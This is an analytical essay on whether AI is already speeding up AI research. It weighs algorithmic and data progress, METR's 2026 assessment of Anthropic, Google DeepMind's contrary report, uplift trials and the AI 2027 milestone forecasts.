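Whichever reading is right, a forecaster can't assume that a fixed stock of chips would yield the past rate of algorithmic progress. Forethought notes that progress could be faster or slower. If larger training runs open up new kinds of improvement, a company that froze its compute at a much higher level than today's might find more to discover than past researchers did. After looking into scale dependence, Ho considers a software-only explosion less likely than he did before, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a year at about 15 percent.

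Finding new algorithms also requires chips. If a company uses nine tenths of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, cancelling its final training runs would free enough compute for only 11 percent more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. With a fixed stock of chips, such a company would have to get more from each experiment, and the evidence on how far extra labour can replace experiments is inconclusive.

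### Better data counted as better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is largely a misnomer. He observes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to training text that covers the skills people test, such as mathematics and programming. AI companies pay experts to write much of this text, and he puts the yearly revenue of two leading suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

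Millidge relied on his experience in the field and offered little detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change mattered more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this test. They took a representative public training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

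Their combined improvement was 1.57 times a year, about half of Ho's rate. Scale probably explains some of the shortfall, since the largest runs used only 10^19 operations. The balance could also shift in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. They add that much work on model design kept enormous training runs from breaking down and was never meant to save compute. Tests on small models can't show that benefit.

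This changes what algorithmic progress implies for the two models of AI growth. Text written by paid experts is an outside input, like chips, so part of what forecasters have counted as better software was build-out. But data may be less closely tied to training compute than the Transformer was. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

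AI may also be able to take over much of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han quote, says that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by filtering text in different ways and training a small model on each version. Filtering is limited by the amount of text available, so writing new exercises and building simulated workplaces for AI to practise in could go further. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

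### What AI has contributed

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the clearest early case of AI improving the software that trains it. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 percent. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavily used calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for Google's chips.

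AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent. The kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain a year, algorithms improve by 1 percent about every three days. Gemini models were speeding up the training of later Gemini models, which completed the feedback loop, but the effect was too small to see in a graph of capabilities. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide.

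Later examples are larger but narrower. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for two days to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, for an 11 percent gain. Another system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human version of a kernel for predicting protein structures by more than 15 percent. The experts who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best human ones, "but executed better". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a helper model that made text generation over 15 percent more efficient. METR (2026) cautions that such successes get reported while most failures do not.

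By April 2026, the NanoGPT contest's organisers had credited four of its 77 records partly to AI agents. One cut training time by about 1 percent by replacing slow code with library calls, and another saved about as much by merging two operations on the chip. In a third, an agent called Station found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its own settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but found them similar to a random selection of recent human records, so these four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

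### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how AI could keep making discoveries without permanently speeding up research. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. An agent picks fast and cheaply but can't reach above a certain height. If the agent can reach a share λ of the apples, then

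share remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The table assumes that agents can reach 60 percent of the apples and that a unit spent on agents works ten times as fast as a unit spent on people (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). In the last column, the company pays for agents until a further unit spent on people would find more apples, which happens after 2.6 units.

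| Total spending | Left with agents only | Left with people only | Left with agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 2 | 48% | 82% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

Agents make far more progress than people at first, but then they stop making progress, and people overtake them at about 9 units of spending. Using both is better than using either alone. Once the company goes back to paying people, each unit spent on them removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as it would have if agents had never existed. Agents therefore move progress forward once without changing its later rate, whereas in most models of AI-driven research, better AI raises the rate permanently.

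Progress jumps again when a new agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't. If companies release better models every few months, these jumps look like steady acceleration, but it lasts only as long as the models keep improving. For agents to sustain it without people, each doubling of their time horizon has to let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain.

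That probably varies a lot between kinds of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on prompts and tools, where each trial takes little compute, and badly on pretraining, where testing an idea may require a large run. They estimated that in March 2026 agents could advance a well-studied problem as much as a skilled person would in a week to a month. Running the agent a second time doesn't add another month's worth of progress.

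The model fits METR's experiment on the same contest, in which agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Humans needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, and most of that time went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. But progress could be faster than the model implies, because the model ignores the help AI gives people and assumes a fixed tree, while in practice a deep human discovery often creates new easy ones for agents to make.

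### Whether discovery has sped up

If AI is making research faster, discoveries should be more frequent, regardless of who is credited with them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked in public records from three fields for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026.

| Field | Examples | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026. cURL: 9 in 2025, 36 by late June 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
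| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers: 377 in January 2026, 743 in July. Three problems from well-known lists solved with AI | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimising algorithms | Stockfish chess program: about 50 rating points a year, as before | No clear acceleration |

Optimisation matters most for self-improvement, but it had the weakest results of any field. None of the seven records METR tracked had clearly changed pace by August 2026. Only one change in Stockfish's history was credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 percent faster. An AI system did set the latest recognised record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, but people had made improvements of similar size before.

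METR called this a puzzle, given how many optimisation successes AI companies had announced, and suggested several explanations. One is that people have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its model for this. Optimisation may also be harder for language models than finding vulnerabilities. Or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. They have reason to hide better training methods, and Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models. Public records may therefore miss the discoveries that would show feedback.

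The mathematical results were more striking than the optimisations. One of the three solved problems was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. The mathematician Stephen Smale had put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample in 2026.

That result is evidence against the view that AI can make only easy discoveries. It is much weaker evidence of faster AI training, because a counterexample is easy to check, whereas showing that a training method works at full scale takes many chips.

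### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents modify themselves, which sounds much closer to what Yudkowsky meant by seed AI. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of this research, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's foundation model from its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedures. Most self-modifying agents of 2026 rewrite the harness and leave the model unchanged.

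An agent can test a new harness in minutes or hours, without a training run, so rounds of improvement can be short. But a harness can only make better use of abilities the model already has. When those gains run out, further progress requires training a better model, which again takes chips and months of work. The apple-picking model predicts this fast start and early stall.

Other systems do change the model. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the system trains it on a filtered set of those attempts. In Absolute Zero, a model invents its own problems and checks the answers by running code. In both, the model gets better at reasoning, but the training procedure stays as its human designers wrote it.

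Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent from what they call the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. A series of better agents doesn't show that the improver has got better. If it hasn't, the process is repeated optimisation, as it would be under Wen's definition. A fair test would give the first and tenth versions of an improver the same starting agent and the same budget. If the tenth produced no larger gain than the first, self-modification would have made a better agent without making the next improvement easier to find.

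## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies know how good their unreleased models are, how much computing power they use and what their researchers spend their time on. This information could reveal feedback that public records miss, but outsiders rarely see it. METR examined it at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took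 no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it reflects broader ability. The main public evidence is rising scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

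| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

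The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. Unreleased models make that harder to believe, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so the jump could have come from build-out, but the steeper slope after it would still need explaining.

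On dprkay's reading, AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose by about 15 a year before that. If an AECI point equals a point on the public index, 15 points correspond to a tenfold gain in effective compute and 29 points to about an 86-fold gain, so doubling the slope roughly squares the yearly gain.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer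 from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was about to sell shares to the public, so evidence of rapid progress could help it. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, so a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was awkward for him.

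### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Progress can speed up without any feedback. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that approach. METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so these models would explain a further doubling only if the gains from them were growing.

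A more specific objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, they need more computing power to test them, and the company has a strong incentive to supply it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor beyond their old trends, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is then 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that it falls below half. METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't answer this objection, because experiments use a separate pool of computing power. However, Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal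 data.

The two views differ partly because they use "due to AI" in different senses. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But the chips still came from outside, and a shortage would have slowed progress, so Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for separating feedback from build-out.

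The table shows how much AI alone would have raised the pace under each set of assumptions.

| Total pace, compared with before | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 44% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.04 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.18 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 1.40 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 1.84 times |

Only the first row is compatible with feedback too weak to matter. The third row with AI at 80 percent is close to the 1.7 times that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. So the case for some feedback at Anthropic is fairly strong even if METR overestimated AI's contribution by nearly a factor of two.

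### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. They must improve 3 times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.
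2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute also keeps to its old trend, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 times.

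Tadepalli's objection could change the result of the second step. If Anthropic's experimental compute had doubled relative to its old trend, the required uplift would halve, to between 2 and 4.5 times.

Uplift of this kind is a demanding measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold uplift to mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as if every technical employee, working without AI, could fit four hours of work into each hour without getting tired. Those hours include meetings and thinking as well as coding. This uplift is worth more than hiring four times as many people, since larger teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

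Anthropic's staff have reported large and rising gains, though the questions and the people answering them varied.

| Period | Who reported | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| May 2026 | Technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff using internal models | About 12 times |

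Cotra observes that the latest figure is surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because her estimate could be wrong by a large factor, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. wunan suspected that the November 2025 figures were inflated, and Redwood Research, commenting on the same figures, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models gave a true fourfold uplift. Even if the staff now overestimate their uplift by a factor of three, the true figure is about 4, at the bottom of Cotra's initial range.

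### Why a doubled pace may not last

Anthropic kept adding chips and researchers throughout the period METR studied, so the doubled pace doesn't show that feedback alone could sustain an acceleration.

Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive and then stops improving, while staff and experimental compute each keep tripling every year. If labour and compute matter equally, algorithms at first improve 3.2 times as fast as before. In Jones's equation, with no duplicated effort, this advantage shrinks to 1.3 times after one year and 1.1 times after two as ideas get harder to find. If staff and compute stopped growing too, and the return to research were 1, the pace would fall below its old level in under eight months.

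AI's help must therefore keep growing for the pace to stay doubled. The self-reports suggest that it did, with reported uplift tripling in the seven months between Mythos Preview and the internal models of the autumn. At 29 AECI points a year, the models would have gained about 17 points in that time, so reported uplift grew by roughly 7 percent per point. This is less than half of the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires for self-sustaining acceleration, and it counts only labour. The reports are too unreliable to settle whether feedback had passed the threshold, but they give no sign that it had.

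According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for the forecast, but it is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's position moved towards METR's during 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence inadequate because the staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its answer options too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. A company that watches only for full automation implicitly relies on the build-out-first model and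 may notice an acceleration late.

By August, Anthropic was paying attention to partial automation. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to two.

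Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define "dramatic acceleration". The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. Her view is reasonable given METR's overall judgment of about 2, although the main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold.

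### Code, research and computing power

AI companies publish figures about code more often than estimates of their pace of progress. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems. By September the share was over 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

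These figures greatly overstate the effect on research. Anthropic itself said the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. When code takes less effort to produce, engineers also produce code that would not have been worth writing by hand. METR's *Notes* include a test in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the projects' automatic tests.

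Large increases in code are still evidence of some uplift. In another of these notes, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions. The size of the uplift depends heavily on how coding combines with other work. Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code doubles output. If task times simply add up, coding eight times as fast multiplies output by only 1.4, and coding 45 times as fast multiplies it by 1.5. So the jump from 8 to 45 might have made very little difference to research.

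Anthropic's tests of coding ability have a similar limitation. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both results show much better coding, but Anthropic cannot train its models 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware also notes that the company published these unaudited figures days after filing to go public.

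The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. At Anthropic it rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figures may be biased, but only a very large bias could produce a rise of this size.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI is unlikely to have moved so much scarce computing power to agents unless it expected them to be useful. But the share measures an input to research, and its rise doesn't show that the agents sped up research by as much as the company hoped.

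### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

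If code changes were representative of research as a whole and task times added up, AI's 12 percent could make research at most 1.14 times as fast. A speed-up that small would be very hard to detect in an index with only a few new models a year. The finding is therefore good evidence against a doubling at Google DeepMind, but not against weak feedback.

Google DeepMind's index did not show the faster rise that METR picked up at Anthropic. A change that affected the whole industry, such as better public methods, should have sped up both, so the contrast suggests that the cause was specific to Anthropic. That cause might be heavier use of AI in research or a quirk of how Anthropic measures capability. Either way, having a capable model is not enough reason to assume that a company's research will speed up.

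A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called partial recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Conditions may have changed quickly, or he may have been speaking loosely. Both statements could also be true if, as with chip design software, AI is doing a great deal of useful work that only offsets the growing difficulty of research, so the index keeps rising at its old rate. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no estimate of AI's contribution.

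### Trials of researchers' speed

A randomised trial could in principle avoid these problems. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task that experienced developers did on their own open-source projects. The developers believed that AI made them faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (95% interval 2 to 39 percent). The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed remains a strong reason to distrust self-reports.

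METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thought the true gains were probably larger.

The trial had become hard to run because developers did not want to give up AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. If a developer had ten 20-hour tasks, and AI cut two of them to 2 hours but didn't help with the rest, it would save 36 of the 200 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. If the developer held back those two tasks, the trial would show no gain.

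METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An AI company that tried to withhold AI from half of its research teams would run into many of the same difficulties.

To get better answers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more the work is worth to the worker, the team or its leaders) in its May 2026 survey. Speed can exaggerate the benefit if people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The distinction is an improvement, but respondents still have to guess what they would have achieved without AI.

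The newest trial, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

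This trial is the best direct evidence that people can do AI research substantially faster with a newer model than with its predecessor, as the feedback loop requires. But it covers only one task, which suits AI well because a program can measure the result. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Where AI still falls short

METR's capability tests suggest why research has not sped up as much as coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and found that these skills were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's earlier tests.

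Models did worse when the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where learning whether the choice was good may take months.

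METR similarly concluded that AI inside Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. These limits are consistent with the slowdown in an Amdahl-style calculation, in which human judgment takes up a growing share of the remaining time. A large further speed-up remains possible if AI's judgment improves.

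### A late and steep start

Feedback appears to have become important at Anthropic within about a year. When the company assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had already noticed faster progress. It attributed this to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models then available, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by andsoitis. Lifland and colleagues consider a path in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. On that path, the speedup from AI more than tripled in six months, from 20% to 70%.

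The timing supports part of the build-out-first model. For most of the history of machine learning, AI contributed too little to AI research to affect a forecast, and extrapolating from chips, money and researchers worked well. In 2025, AlphaEvolve's improved kernel still saved only 1 percent of Gemini's training time. The effect became large only after AI agents could complete substantial pieces of research, as expected if there is a capability threshold.

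The overlap model better explains what happened next. At Anthropic, the pace probably rose well before crossover, while people still led about three quarters of the research and the company was rapidly adding computing power. This contradicts the strict version of the build-out-first model, in which feedback stays negligible until AI no longer needs human researchers.

But the rise was steeper than one might expect from the gradual build-up in Cotra's 2023 account. It looks more like the variant of Bostrom's example in which AI's research effort grows with a high power of its capability, so the feedback is negligible for years and then becomes large within months. With about a year of data from one company, it is almost impossible to distinguish a steep but smooth curve from a threshold that AI has just crossed.

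## How forecasts built on each model have fared

### One trend, two forecasts

Suppose that outside inputs add 15 points a year to a capability scale, and that AI will be able to do all AI research once it has gained another 90 points. If that trend continues, AI reaches the threshold in six years. Now suppose that people keep adding 15 points a year, but feedback supplies 5 percent of all progress in the first year and 15, 30, 50 and 70 percent in the next four. AI then reaches the threshold in 4.1 years. These shares are invented, but the example requires no breakthrough or jump.

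Feedback also shortens the warning for a government that plans to act when AI is 30 points short of the threshold, from two years on the unchanged trend to 11 months. The government could get an earlier signal by watching the pace of progress, which with feedback is 43 percent above the old trend in the third year. In the strict build-out-first model, the pace gives no such signal because it stays level until AI crosses the threshold.

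A careful forecaster might start again each year and extend the latest year's gain. With feedback, the results look like this:

| Time of forecast | Latest yearly gain | Points still needed | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 90 | 6.0 years from the start |
| After 1 year | 15.8 | 74 | 5.7 years |
| After 2 years | 17.6 | 57 | 5.2 years |
| After 3 years | 21.4 | 35 | 4.6 years |
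| After 4 years | 30 | 5 | 4.2 years |

Each forecast fits the evidence from the year before it but predicts too late a date. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggest that capability build-out and self-improvement overlap, but only weakly, because a faster build-out of chips would have the same effect.

Published forecasts show a similar contrast. In spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an intelligence explosion was three to four years away on existing trends and one to two years away if progress accelerated. By November the gap had narrowed. Lifland and colleagues projected that if the recent pace continued without further acceleration, an AI would outdo the best human researchers in July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes further automation, gave February 2027 when they kept only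 the simulations that matched METR's findings at Anthropic. Part of that difference comes from a higher starting estimate of AI's research judgment. The choice of model matters less once the threshold is close, because feedback has less time to compound.

### The milestones of AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), uses both ideas. It describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and several co-authors publish their forecasts as the AI Futures Project.

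The scenario's later stages come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It sets out four milestones in order and gives each a research multiplier, the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that equal one week with it. It then estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone for people alone |
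|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, on the same terms | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

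The dates come from dividing the research times in the last column by a multiplier that rises between milestones. Nineteen years of research would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave four months.

The multipliers are mostly based on judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If task times added up, even a fivefold gain would require coding to have taken about 80 percent of research time. They reach that figure partly by expecting companies to reorganize their projects around faster coding. Their 80 percent range for the final 95-year gap runs from 2.4 years to a million, so the forecast for superintelligence is close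 to a guess about when the difficulty of research outweighs the gains in speed.

The named milestones resemble the build-out-first model, as does the assumption that training compute stops growing after the first milestone, so that further progress comes from software feedback. But AI is already speeding up research before the superhuman coder arrives, and this speed-up grows between milestones as well as at them. People also remain useful after the first milestone, when human scientists direct large teams of AI coders.

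Cotra's method converts METR's estimate for Anthropic to roughly the same scale. If AI alone raised the total pace to 1.7 times its old level, algorithms were improving 2 to 2.4 times as fast as they would have without AI. That is less than half the multiplier for a superhuman coder, but well above one.

### How its authors changed their minds

The revisions since April 2025 have gone in both directions.

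| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland expects a superhuman coder somewhat later | Criticism of the forecasting model |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding moves 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model | Less speed-up expected before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for it moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
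| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December 2025 change is the clearest case of a forecast date moving because of the choice of model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to expecting less feedback before AI automates all of coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed part of the delay. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task he thought an AI must handle before it could replace human coders from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

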